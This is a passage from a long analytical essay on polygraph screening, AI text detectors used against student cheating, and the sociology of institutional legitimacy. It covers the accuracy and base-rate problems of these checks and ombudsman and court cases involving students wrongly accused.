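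The Council compared the polygraph to older rituals for detecting lies, in which a priest or shaman with secret training used a procedure that everyone trusted. These rituals apparently produced confessions. The Council also heard many accounts of people who admitted serious crimes during polygraph examinations after background checks and ordinary interviews had found nothing. It did not doubt these accounts, and other evidence later confirmed many of the admissions. But the Council could not tell whether the admissions resulted from the test, the interviewer's skill or the fear of detection.

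Researchers can study the fear separately by using a fake machine. In *The Bogus Pipeline* (1971), Jones and Sigall described experiments in which they convinced people that a device could measure their true attitudes, then asked them to predict what it would show. They reasoned that "no one wants to be second-guessed by a machine", so people would answer honestly to avoid being contradicted.

In four experiments, people connected to the device seemed much more willing to express negative feelings they would normally hide, such as dislike of Black or disabled people. Jones and Sigall acknowledged that the lie detector's reputation had made their task much easier. They were unsure why the method worked, because fear of exposure was only one of several possible explanations.

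Later research supports the basic effect. *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found that people connected to a fake device gave fewer answers meant to make themselves look good. The effect was larger when researchers asked people to guess the machine's output. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley's meta-analysis of smoking studies found that people connected to a fake device were more likely to admit to smoking frequently. In later experiments, some participants still insisted that the machine was accurate after researchers told them it was not.

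These experiments are good evidence that belief in a machine can make people more candid. They are weaker evidence about spies and criminals, because a spy who confesses risks life in prison, not just the embarrassment of admitting to smoking or prejudice in a psychology laboratory. The experiments also don't show that the polygraph's measurements help, since the effect occurs without any. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real.

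### Polygraph tests for sex offenders

UK researchers have tried to measure this usefulness in a series of studies of sex offenders on probation. Probation officers want to know, for instance, whether an offender has been alone with a child, which the offender has an obvious reason to hide. In the debate, Grubin described how the studies developed.

The first study was a small pilot in the early 2000s. Researchers approached more than 100 offenders, and a little over 30 took part. Probation officers considered the participants model cases and expected to learn nothing new, but nearly all the participants made significant new disclosures. About a third of the disclosures revealed risks that required immediate action, such as the active grooming of young children.

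A larger study then compared probation areas that used the polygraph with areas that did not. The areas with testing had about five times as many new disclosures relevant to managing offenders. But the participants were volunteers, and critics suspected that people forced to take the test would disclose less.

A 2007 law therefore set up a trial of mandatory tests. Grubin led their introduction, while the University of Kent led the evaluation under the Ministry of Justice, so the program's main advocate was not evaluating his own work. Grubin says the findings strongly supported the test's usefulness. Mandatory testing of sex offenders went national in 2014, and the UK now also tests some domestic abusers and people convicted of terrorism offenses.

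Vrij accepts that polygraph tests lead to more disclosures, but doubts that the polygraph itself is the reason. The session includes a long interview, and modern interview techniques also get people to talk. The polygraph also comes last, and any further conversation, including an interview held after the test, might produce new disclosures. Grubin replies that offenders have already been through ordinary interviews and still reveal more when they take the test.

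Comparing areas with and without the polygraph cannot show whether the machine or the extra interview leads offenders to disclose more, because areas with testing get both. A better trial would randomly assign offenders to a real polygraph, a fake one, or an equally long interview with no machine. If the real and fake machines produced the same number of disclosures, and both produced more than the interview, offenders' belief in the machine would explain the difference. If the interview produced as many as either machine, probation services could drop both the machine and the deception.

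More disclosures may not make anyone safer either. Vrij said in the debate that polygraph testing has no effect on reoffending. Grubin countered that there is no evidence either way, because nobody has done the necessary long-term study. But officers can use a disclosure to stop a dangerous situation, and Grubin argues that it is an improvement if they used to miss 100 pieces of information and now miss 10. His figures are illustrative, but the argument is reasonable as long as officers do not relax their supervision of people who pass.

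### What is wrong with the bluff

A bluff stops working when people learn that it is a bluff. The Council expected evidence against the polygraph's accuracy to undercut its usefulness in the long run. An agency that relies on the bluff therefore has little reason to fund good research or publish the results. Secrecy can also hide real weaknesses. Some polygraph manufacturers ignored the Council's requests for technical information, even though the Council offered to sign binding nondisclosure agreements.

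The bluff would do the least harm if employees overestimated the polygraph and security officials did not. This is hard to arrange because the officials work in the same agencies and may have to take the test themselves. The Council worried more about overconfidence among these officials than about any loss of deterrence, because overconfident officials might relax other precautions.

The penalties are another problem. According to the Council, the test deters people only if they believe that it will probably catch them and that failing it will have serious consequences. If an agency never acts on failed tests, people will eventually stop fearing them, but if it punishes people for failing, some of them will be innocent. The Council advised agencies that insist on screening to use a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. This is fairer to employees but probably makes the test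 a weaker deterrent.

The bluff also works worst on the most dangerous people. Suppose ten employees have broken the rules, and eight confess because they believe the machine works. The other two were not fooled, and they may now have a pass on their records. The Council warned that if the polygraph succeeds only because people fear detection, it will fail with well-trained spies.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for the Soviet Union, according to Stars and Stripes. The psychologist David Lykken, a pioneer of polygraph research, argued that the test had served as "a shield" for traitors. The Federation of American Scientists quoted him as saying that those who passed became "immune to commonsense suspicions". One case cannot show how often the polygraph protects spies in this way, but a single spy can do enormous damage.

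The pressure to confess also affects innocent people. Any interrogation that convinces people the evidence against them is overwhelming risks producing false confessions. An examiner as confident as those in the Center for Inquiry's example could tell an innocent employee that the machine has found a problem and ask for an explanation. The employee might invent something minor to end the session. Guilty people can do the same, as Vrij pointed out. Someone who fails the test is unlikely to volunteer a crime that would send them back to prison, and may offer a smaller one that satisfies the examiner. An agency that measures success by counting admissions will include all of these unless it checks whether they are true.

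### From spy screening to leak investigations

Neither major review did much to reduce federal demand for polygraphs. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them, but government agencies could continue. By July 2006, 24 federal agencies had polygraph programs, with about 600 examiners, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Use of Polygraph Examinations in the Department of Justice* (2006). Three law enforcement agencies had given about 28,000 tests to job applicants in four years. The Department of Energy, however, cut back its screening in October 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007).

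To check the quality of federal polygraph programs, inspectors review 50 to 100 of an agency's recent examinations and judge the program against 118 criteria. They check, for instance, that people signed consent forms and that the charts support the examiner's conclusions. But a chart can support a conclusion that is wrong, so an agency could pass the inspection without knowing how many liars it had missed. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the inspector general's report did not consider whether the polygraph was scientifically reliable.

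In 2014 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, issued a directive on polygraph tests for security clearances and sensitive jobs across the executive branch. It allowed agencies to "expand an existing polygraph program" or start a new one. The subjects for testing included espionage, sabotage and unauthorized disclosure of classified information. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that polygraph testing was "here to stay".

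The leak investigations of 2025 went further, because some concerned unclassified information. Reuters interviewed nine current and former federal employees, and the campaign site AntiPolygraph.org reproduced part of the resulting article in *Trump Administration Using Polygraphs to Investigate Unclassified Leaks*. After unclassified information appeared in the press, managers at the Departments of Homeland Security, Justice and Defense told staff that they would have to take polygraph tests. Employees at Homeland Security heard that they could be fired for refusing.

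Some of these tests were about a known incident. After details of a March 2025 meeting leaked, Homeland Security ordered tests for at least four attendees, including Cameron Hamilton, the acting head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Even then, a concealed information test about the meeting would not have helped, because everyone who attended knew what was said. Investigators could have used one only if they knew details of the leak itself, such as when and how the reporter received the information.

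Other tests were closer to general screening, the use for which the evidence is weakest. Four employees said Homeland Security managers ordered tests because they suspected staff might be talking to reporters, not necessarily because anything had leaked.

"We can, should, and will polygraph personnel," a department spokesperson said in a statement to NPR. In 2026 the Pentagon was still using polygraphs to look for leaks, this time among the military's Joint Staff. AntiPolygraph.org, which campaigns against the test, says there is no documented case of a polygraph solving a federal leak investigation. Agencies may keep their successes secret, but one public example would refute the claim.

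The tests may still discourage leaks. One Homeland Security employee resigned when asked to take a test, for fear of a false accusation. Stars and Stripes reported in April 2025 that contractors with security clearances said they could not risk speaking to journalists in case their next polygraph included a question about it. If the aim is to stop staff from talking to the press, a polygraph can help even if it never identifies a leaker. But employees who cannot predict what the examiner will ask, or whether they will pass, may also avoid conversations that are legal.

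## AI text detectors: a score in place of a judgment

The polygraph depends partly on what the person taking the test believes, while software meant to detect AI-written text depends more on what the person reading the result believes. A detector gives a teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay a percentage in seconds. Without one, the teacher has the unpleasant job of comparing the essay with earlier work, asking for drafts and questioning a student who may deny everything, and may still end up making an accusation based on personal opinion.

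Detectors may be popular because a score relieves teachers and disciplinary panels of deciding whether students' work is their own. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a US survey covering the 2024–25 school year, in which 71 percent of teachers felt that working this out added to their burden. Turnitin, a leading seller of plagiarism-detection software, promotes its AI detector partly on these grounds. *In the AI arms race, teachers can use detection tools* (Nelson, 2026), by a Turnitin director, cites a survey in which 26 percent of teachers felt able to spot AI-written work, down from 42 percent in 2023.

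The teaching center at the University of Kentucky warns that people tend to treat a machine's output as more authoritative than it is, even when they know its limits. A good detector could therefore replace a teacher's judgment as much as a bad detector could, or more.

### How a detector produces a score

Detectors look for statistical patterns that are more common in AI writing than in human writing. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three of them in June 2026, GPTZero measures how predictable the wording is and whether that varies across a text. Pangram and Originality.ai use classifiers, programs that learn the differences from examples.

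The detector turns these patterns into a score and labels a text as AI-written if the score reaches a threshold. As in a polygraph test, choosing a threshold that reduces false accusations increases misses.

Scores from different products do not mean the same thing. Some estimate the probability that AI wrote a text, but Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text that it attributes to AI. A Turnitin score of 80 percent therefore does not mean an 80 percent chance that the student cheated. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that Turnitin acknowledged six weeks after the launch that users found this confusing.

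Even a high probability from an AI detector does not prove that AI wrote a text. It is based only on the text's resemblance to AI writing, and some people write that way, especially in genres that reward standard phrases. Teachers also have no original to compare with the student's text, as they do when a plagiarism checker finds a copied source.

### Accuracy in 2023

The first detectors deserved their bad reputation. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy" (TechCrunch, cited in Vanderbilt University, 2023). The same year, Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools, including Turnitin's (Plagiarism Today, *Additional Challenges to Detecting AI Writing*, 2023). None was reliable enough for high-stakes decisions, according to Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students*.

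The most damaging result came from Liang and colleagues at Stanford, who ran 91 English proficiency exam essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of these essays on average, but did far better on essays by US pupils writing in their first language. Many detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing carefully in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns.

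Critics, including Do and Aformeziem, still cite the 61 percent figure. It is good evidence about seven detectors from 2023, but it does not measure the error rate of products on sale in 2026.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag entirely human text as AI-written. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial products and an older open-source one on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from four AI models. Epoch AI later tested the same commercial products on 495 human passages, all published before ChatGPT's release, and 297 AI passages written from simple prompts. The table gives the 2025 results at a threshold of 0.5 and Epoch AI's 2026 results at each product's default setting.

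| Detector | Human text flagged, 2025 | AI text missed, 2025 (range across AI models) | Human text flagged, 2026 | AI text missed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | not tested | not tested |

RoBERTa missed almost no AI text because it flagged almost everything. In 2026, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 16 of 165 human-written fiction passages but only 3 of 330 blog and scientific passages. A school therefore cannot assume that an error rate measured on one kind of writing will hold for another.

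Jabarian and Imas also used the accuracy index that the National Research Council applied to the polygraph. The commercial detectors scored at least 0.96 for every genre and AI model, while the polygraph's median in laboratory studies was 0.86. A good detector is far better at telling whether a person or a machine wrote a whole passage than a polygraph is at detecting lies.

These studies used novels, news, résumés, reviews and work by established writers, but no student essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on something closer to classroom writing, essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, and again found very low false-positive rates. But the rates rose when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts, which mean that a text seems partly human and partly AI. With GPTZero, counting these verdicts and accepting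 less confident ones raised the rate about tenfold.

None of these three studies covered Turnitin, which many universities use. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reported that the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through it, some human, some AI-generated and some mixed. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if all 81 essays had been human, flagging none would be consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3.6 percent. Turnitin says that it tests to keep the rate under 1 percent and accepts that it will miss some AI text as a result.

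A low score from an AI text detector is weak evidence that a student wrote an essay unaided, because detectors miss some AI text. An English teacher at College of the Canyons in California told reporters that the software overlooked much of the AI writing it scanned. In Epoch AI's test, all three detectors did worse on AI text that was less typical of a chatbot, missing 10 to 18 percent of it.

### Text that is partly AI-written

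Many students draft something themselves and then ask an AI tool to improve the English. Detectors do much worse with this mixed text than with text written entirely by a student or a chatbot, and the rules about it are often unclear.

In Atamhenwan's test, Turnitin's percentages were consistently wrong for essays that mixed human and AI writing. Turnitin often overstated the AI share when it was really 15 to 40 percent and understated it when it was 70 percent or more. Its scores could therefore make the difference between students who used AI a little and those who used it heavily look smaller than it was.

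*Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested how much language models have to polish human-written texts before detectors flag them. After "extremely minor" edits by one model, Pangram flagged 43 percent of the texts and GPTZero flagged 65 percent. Both companies have updated their products since then, but the problem persists.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested five AI detectors on peer reviews. If a conference let reviewers polish their wording with AI but not generate the review, all five would flag too many people who had followed the rule. If the conference banned AI entirely, Pangram would classify 75 percent of the polished reviews as human, and GPTZero about 11 percent. The two products agree almost perfectly on purely human or purely AI text, so this gap probably reflects where each company sets its threshold for calling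 text AI-written more than a difference in accuracy.

To judge whether a student misused AI, a school first has to decide what help it allows. It then needs evidence of how the student worked, which the finished text may not contain. No score threshold can replace these steps. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* points out that a high score may even reflect AI use that the student declared.

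The research supports using a good detector to choose which essays to examine more closely, or to estimate how common fully AI-written text is in a large collection. It does not justify finding someone guilty of misconduct from a score alone, or setting a rule that depends on the exact percentage.

### Small error rates and large universities

Vanderbilt University showed in 2023 why even a low false-positive rate can be a problem. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. If Turnitin's AI detector had existed then, it could have wrongly flagged 750 of them at the 1 percent false-positive rate the company claimed. This assumes that people wrote all the papers, which is reasonable because ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year.

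The chance that a flag is correct depends on the base rate, the share of essays that are AI-written. Turnitin (2026) reported that about 15 percent of essays submitted since October 2025 were more than 80 percent AI-written, up from 3 percent in 2023. Those figures come from its own detector, but a survey cited by Do suggests a similar level, with 12 percent of UK undergraduates saying they put AI-generated text straight into their work.

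Suppose a detector catches 85 percent of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones. If 3 percent of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers were AI-written, the detector would flag about 1,913 AI-written papers and 728 human-written ones, so 72 percent of its flags would be correct. If 15 percent were AI-written, it would flag about 9,563 AI-written papers and 638 human-written ones, and 94 percent of its flags would be correct.

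A detector's flags are therefore much more likely to be correct than those of a polygraph looking for ten spies among 10,000 employees, though 638 is still a lot of students to accuse wrongly. Being right more often also makes a detector easier to trust too much. If 15 out of 16 flags are correct, a teacher may go months without seeing a false one, and may then not believe a student who is wrongly flagged.

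The risk also builds up over a degree. If a student submits 40 papers and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is about 33 percent. The errors are probably not independent, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing style once is likely to do it again. The detector would then flag fewer honest students, but it would flag some of them several times.

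Jabarian and Imas suggest starting from the error rate an institution can tolerate. A university might decide to accept at most 5 false flags per 1,000 human texts, adjust each detector's threshold to meet that limit, and choose the detector that misses the least AI text. Pangram was the only one in their study to meet this limit without becoming much worse at detecting AI text. The method is sensible, but a university still has to decide how many honest students it is willing to put under suspicion.

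### Why schools buy detectors

In a Center for Democracy & Technology survey, Laird and colleagues found that 43 percent of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 used detectors regularly in 2024–25, up from 39 percent the year before, and another 27 percent had tried them. K-12 Dive reported that in an earlier survey by the center, two-thirds of teachers said their schools had given them no guidance on how to respond when they suspected a student of using AI against the rules. A score is especially tempting to teachers who have not been told what else would count as evidence.

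Many universities got an AI detector without choosing one separately, because in April 2023 Turnitin added AI detection to the plagiarism checker they already had under contract. Vanderbilt received less than 24 hours' notice and at first had no way to turn the feature off. By July, almost 98 percent of the institutions using Turnitin had enabled it, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023). Because the detector came with a product they already used, that figure is weak evidence that 98 percent wanted it.

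Defaults affect individual teachers too. Wendy Brill-Wynkoop, a photography professor at College of the Canyons, had largely stopped using Turnitin's plagiarism checker because searching Google for suspicious phrases worked well enough. Then the college built Turnitin into the system where she read student papers, and she found herself checking its reports again. Once connected to such a system, Turnitin scans every assignment by default, whether or not the teacher suspects anything. Her story appears in *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025), Undark's republication of an investigation by the news organizations CalMatters and The Markup.

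The California State University system paid an extra $163,000 for AI detection in 2025, about 15 percent of its $1.1 million Turnitin bill, according to The Markup (2025). The Markup found more than $15 million in Turnitin purchases at 57 California institutions over several years, mostly for the older plagiarism software. Prices per student varied widely, with community colleges paying more than California State, which paid more than the University of California, Berkeley.

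The alternatives take longer. A ten-minute conversation about each of 75,000 papers would take 12,500 hours, about a year's work for six or seven people. Aformeziem, who wants UK universities to stop treating scores as their main evidence, concedes that universities under financial pressure have turned to detection software because oral exams and staged assignments take more staff time.

Undark also reported that many faculty members still wanted the tool, partly to discourage students from using ChatGPT. But administrators from the California State chancellor's office and two other institutions, all of whom sometimes teach, said they did not use Turnitin in their own courses, though they defended their institutions' licenses. Not having to judge for themselves whether a student used AI may explain why faculty ask for the tool, but it cannot explain why these administrators defend paying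 for a tool they do not use.

### What happens to accused students

In a survey of US high school students, one in five said that they or someone they knew had been wrongly accused of using AI to cheat, according to Undark. The share who had been accused themselves could be lower, since many students can know the same person. Worried about false accusations, some honest students run their essays through several detectors before submitting them. Nilka Desiree Abbas, a native Spanish speaker, began photographing her assignments in progress after a professor accused her of using ChatGPT and she received a zero.

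In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, released summaries of six complaints about AI, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. In four of the complaints, detection software had flagged a student's work.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *AI and academic misconduct* describes one complaint from an autistic student who received a zero for an essay. The student said that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as genuine. The panel had compared the new essay with the student's other work but had not shared all of that evidence. The Office upheld the complaint, and the university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

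In another case, a university called an international student to an oral exam because of a Turnitin result, then gave the student a zero after a poor performance. It had not shown the student any evidence beforehand. The examiners asked about the subject but never about how the student had written the coursework. The Office upheld this complaint too.

A third student, who was not a native speaker of English, told examiners about looking up synonyms on Google. The university treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase, and did not consider whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native writers. The Office partly upheld the student's complaint, though it accepted a separate finding that the student had received too much help from another person.

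The fourth essay contained references that did not exist. Missing references are better evidence than a score because anyone can check them. But the student blamed careless notes and supplied earlier drafts, and the university agreed to reconsider the case after the Office questioned whether it had properly considered that explanation.

The other two complaints failed. In one, the Office found that the student had told examiners about using AI for a dissertation without declaring it. In the other, an MBA student complained about feedback on a dissertation and cited an AI detector as evidence that AI had written part of the feedback. The university replied that its staff had not used AI.

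Four of the six cases selected by an ombudsman began with a flag from an AI detector. In all four, the university also held an oral exam, compared essays or checked references, so the cases do not support Aformeziem's claim that UK universities frequently base misconduct cases on a score alone. But panels then ignored the student's explanation or gave too few reasons for rejecting it. Panels seem to have been less careful with the rest of the evidence because of the score, though six selected cases cannot show how common this is.

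The Office's *Casework note* says that the university must prove misconduct and that the student does not have to disprove it. It also says that panels should understand the software's limitations, weigh its results against other evidence and consider whether their assumptions could be biased against a student's writing style.

A New York case shows how several people can handle a decision without any of them clearly making it. In November 2024, Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, submitted a history essay after working with a tutor from the university's support program. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100 percent. His professor gave him a zero and reported him to the academic integrity officer. Newby denied using AI and sent in results from two other detectors, both of which gave a 0 percent chance that AI had written the essay.

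The officer notified Newby that the professor had found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. But the professor then told Newby in an email that he had expected the officer's team to "make their own decision". The office had instead treated the professor's report as the judgment. When Newby appealed, the same officer rejected the appeal, saying that a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient.

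Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation, and the university had denied Newby an adviser and ignored his evidence. His appeal went to the original decision-maker, so it was not a real appeal. The court did not decide whether Turnitin was accurate or who wrote the essay. A 0 from one detector does not disprove a 100 from another, so the contradictory scores could not have settled the matter, and someone had to talk to Newby and his tutor and weigh what they said.

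### Universities that switched detection off

Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023. It cited the likely number of false accusations, bias against non-native speakers, and Turnitin's refusal to explain in detail how the tool worked. Montclair State University followed in November, citing false positives and similar decisions at Vanderbilt and other universities, according to its *Automatic Detection of AI Writing*.

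More universities have dropped detection since then, even though the best detectors have improved. The University of Waterloo in Canada did so in September 2025 because of cost, unreliability and bias. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* says that no product on the market can effectively identify AI-generated text. That claim was too strong, given the results Jabarian and Imas published the same month, but it is much closer to the truth for polished or mixed text.

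Other universities gave reasons that had little to do with accuracy. Curtin University in Western Australia switched the feature off from January 2026 to foster "trust and clarity", according to its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025). Murdoch University said it had reviewed its settings "to align with other Western Australian universities", so imitation can help end a check as well as spread one. California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo canceled its whole Turnitin contract because faculty use was too low to justify the cost.

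A university that turns off its detector still has to deal with suspicious essays. Murdoch still reviews work and refers some students for investigation. Vanderbilt advises teachers to compare an essay with the student's earlier writing, look for invented sources and talk to the student. Teachers must again take the time to judge each case themselves, and their suspicions can be biased too. In a survey that Undark describes, Black teenagers were twice as likely as white or Latino teenagers to say that teachers had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated, and the researchers partly blamed teachers' bias. A university could compare how many accusations it made, and how many it later withdrew, before and after turning off the detector to find out whether students are better off without it.

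## Legitimacy: adopting what others expect

When the Department of Energy cut back its polygraph testing in 2006, it kept part of the program, partly because Congress had required it to have one. Sociologists explain decisions like this by an organization's need for legitimacy, meaning that regulators, peers and the public see it as properly run. If they think a properly run organization should have a certain check, adopting the check brings support even if it detects nothing. This differs from security theater because the check reassures people about the organization rather than about a danger.

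### Procedures as myths

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) is the classic statement of this explanation. Most theories at the time held that organizations have formal rules and procedures because these help coordinate complicated work. But researchers kept finding that employees often broke the rules and that inspections were too vague to control much. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why formal procedures were so common without assuming that the procedures worked.

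They answered that many procedures are "myths", meaning that people share a belief that the procedure is the proper way to reach a goal and take this for granted without looking at the results. The belief can be true. A procedure may work well in one place, and then laws, professional training and public opinion make it hard for anyone else to refuse it.

A company that puts up No Smoking signs protects itself against charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces the ban. Economic forecasts can make a company's plans look sound to investors even if nobody reads or believes the forecasts. Job applicants and government agencies tend to trust an employer that uses accepted hiring methods, such as personality tests.

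Procedures adopted for these reasons may get in the way of an organization's work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations cope by decoupling, which means leaving a gap between the formal procedures and the daily work. Staff solve practical problems informally, and managers avoid measurements that would expose the gap. They wrote that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and that schools play down measures of achievement. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because this is more predictable than inspecting the work.

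The theory should apply best where results are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan noted that a customer can inspect a car and sue its maker, but that it is much harder to prove that a high school graduate is defective. Polygraph screening is more like schooling, because nobody knows which spies it missed.

The 1977 paper illustrates its argument with examples but reports no new data. It also takes no position on whether decoupling is bad for society overall.

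### Pressure from governments, peers and professions

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so alike, and attributed it to coercive, mimetic and normative pressures. Powell had watched brightly dressed students run into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out looking like businesspeople, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*.

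Coercive pressure comes from governments and others with power over an organization. New York City requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organizations to copy one another. Murdoch University was responding to it if the university changed its AI detection settings mainly to match others in Western Australia. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same ideas of good practice and carry them between employers. Meyer and Rowan gave the example of psychologists, who developed a theory of how to select staff and certified people as specialists in it. Personnel departments then appeared in many kinds of organizations.

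A law can also create expectations that go beyond what it requires. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced the personnel practices of 52 organizations over time. The civil rights laws of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, and formal grievance procedures for nonunion staff then spread. The laws banned discrimination but did not require these procedures, although courts later gave employers some credit for having them.

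How to end a bad check depends on the kind of pressure that keeps it in place. A check required by law stays until someone changes the law, but if organizations keep a check because they imitate each other, a few prominent ones may be able to lead others to drop it, as Vanderbilt seems to have done with Turnitin's AI detector.

### Rules that nobody follows and rules that do not help

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization has a rule but does not follow it, as when people smoke in a room with a No Smoking sign. In means–ends decoupling, the organization follows the rule, but the rule does not serve its goal. The TSA's behavior screening program, SPOT, was closer to means–ends decoupling, because officers did carry it out.

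Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and consequential form. Demands for accountability push organizations to do what their policies say, but it is often unclear whether the policies achieve anything. As a result, organizations become more complex, keep reforming themselves and often divert resources from their main goals. SPOT fits the pattern of repeated reform and diverted resources fairly well. TSA revised its list of suspicious signs without good evidence for most of those it kept, and the program used officers who could have been doing ordinary screening.

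An inspector who watches staff work can tell whether they follow a rule but not whether the rule is useful, so an organization that carefully follows a useless rule may get an excellent report. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors were increasingly checking that an organization had systems for controlling its work and spending less time on the work itself. The federal inspections of polygraph programs are an example. Checking controls is a sensible way to save effort if someone has already shown that the controls work.

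Visible compliance can also coexist with poor results when nobody believes in a myth. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a company that sells an AI system to a customer that sets a minimum for how open the system must be to auditing. More openness costs the seller money and makes it easier for a regulator to prove the seller is at fault, so the seller provides only the minimum. The seller then reduces harm only until further effort would cost more than it saves in expected penalties. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance" if the seller does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

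In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the seller makes no effort, and the best outcome for society is to reduce it to zero. If switching to another seller would be very expensive, the customer has little reason to monitor the system, and the chance of harm falls only to 37 percent. If switching is cheaper, it falls to 27 percent, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. The inputs are invented, so only the direction of these changes means much. The seller meets the same visible requirement in all three cases, so a customer who looked only at compliance could not tell them apart.

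### Objections to the argument

Applied to safety checks, the legitimacy explanation rests on four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a check works.
2. They judge an organization partly by whether it has the check.
3. The organization adopts the check to win their approval.
4. It then avoids evaluating the check, so a useless check can survive.

Outsiders sometimes know more than this argument assumes. Covert testers can try to carry fake bombs through a checkpoint, and governments collect records of workplace injuries. Meyer and Rowan themselves warned against assuming that results will always be hard to judge. In their account, American schools once provided fairly specific training that people judged by strict standards, and only later came to rely on certification. Presumably a field can also move from relying on certification to judging results.

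Judging an organization by its procedures can also be reasonable. If a procedure is easier for well-run organizations to adopt than for badly run ones, having it is evidence of quality. Injury records provide some data on whether this is true of a particular certificate.

The claim about motives is harder to test because an organization that copies its peers may want their approval or may assume that they have looked into the matter and know something it does not. Researchers have tried to distinguish adoption out of need from adoption to meet others' expectations by comparing early and late adopters.

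Finally, a procedure adopted for show may come to be taken seriously. Meyer and Rowan observed that public commitments bind the people who make them, and that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things run properly. A safety manager appointed to impress a customer, for example, might still try to do the job well. Outsiders can also demand an evaluation, as Congress did with behavior detection.

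### Early and late adopters

If a procedure spreads because people expect it, the organizations that need it most should adopt it first, and later ones should adopt it whether they need it or not. In 1983 the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker tested this on civil service reform in 167 American cities. The reform replaced patronage with competitive exams for city jobs and protected employees from dismissal for political reasons.

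Where state law required the reform, cities adopted it quickly. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and Tolbert and Zucker compared how well a city's characteristics predicted adoption in successive periods. Early on, larger cities and those with a larger middle class were more likely to adopt it. These characteristics later stopped predicting adoption, though the reform kept spreading. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that cities that acted before 1915 were trying to solve particular administrative problems, while later ones were adopting what had become the accepted way to run a city.

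This conclusion relies heavily on a correlation disappearing, which can happen for other reasons. Once the cities with the most obvious need have adopted a reform, the remaining cities may be too similar for their characteristics to predict adoption well. Later adopters may also have had needs that nobody measured. Ruhil (2003), in *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, studied 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found that local and state conditions largely determined when and where reform happened. These conditions included city size, the share of foreign-born residents and the way the city held elections. Late adoption may therefore have depended more on local circumstances than the 1983 study suggests. But one of Ruhil's factors was whether the state had its own merit system, which could have put pressure on cities to adopt one.

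A reform that spreads partly because others expect it can still be useful. Aneja and Xu (2023) studied post offices in more than 2,300 cities between 1875 and 1905, as the federal civil service law reached them at different times. After the reform, delivery errors fell and productivity rose, especially in election years, when the reform prevented some of the usual staff turnover. The study covers a federal reform, so it does not show that city reforms worked equally well, but late adopters may have gained more than approval.

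*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) combined survey and archival data on more than 2,700 US hospitals to study total quality management, a set of methods for continually finding and fixing faults in how people work. Early adopters adapted the methods to their own hospitals and gained efficiency, while later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting the standard version. This is stronger evidence than the dates of civil service reform because it covers what hospitals did with the program and what they gained from it. However, early adopters may have been better managed to begin with, which would explain part of their gains.

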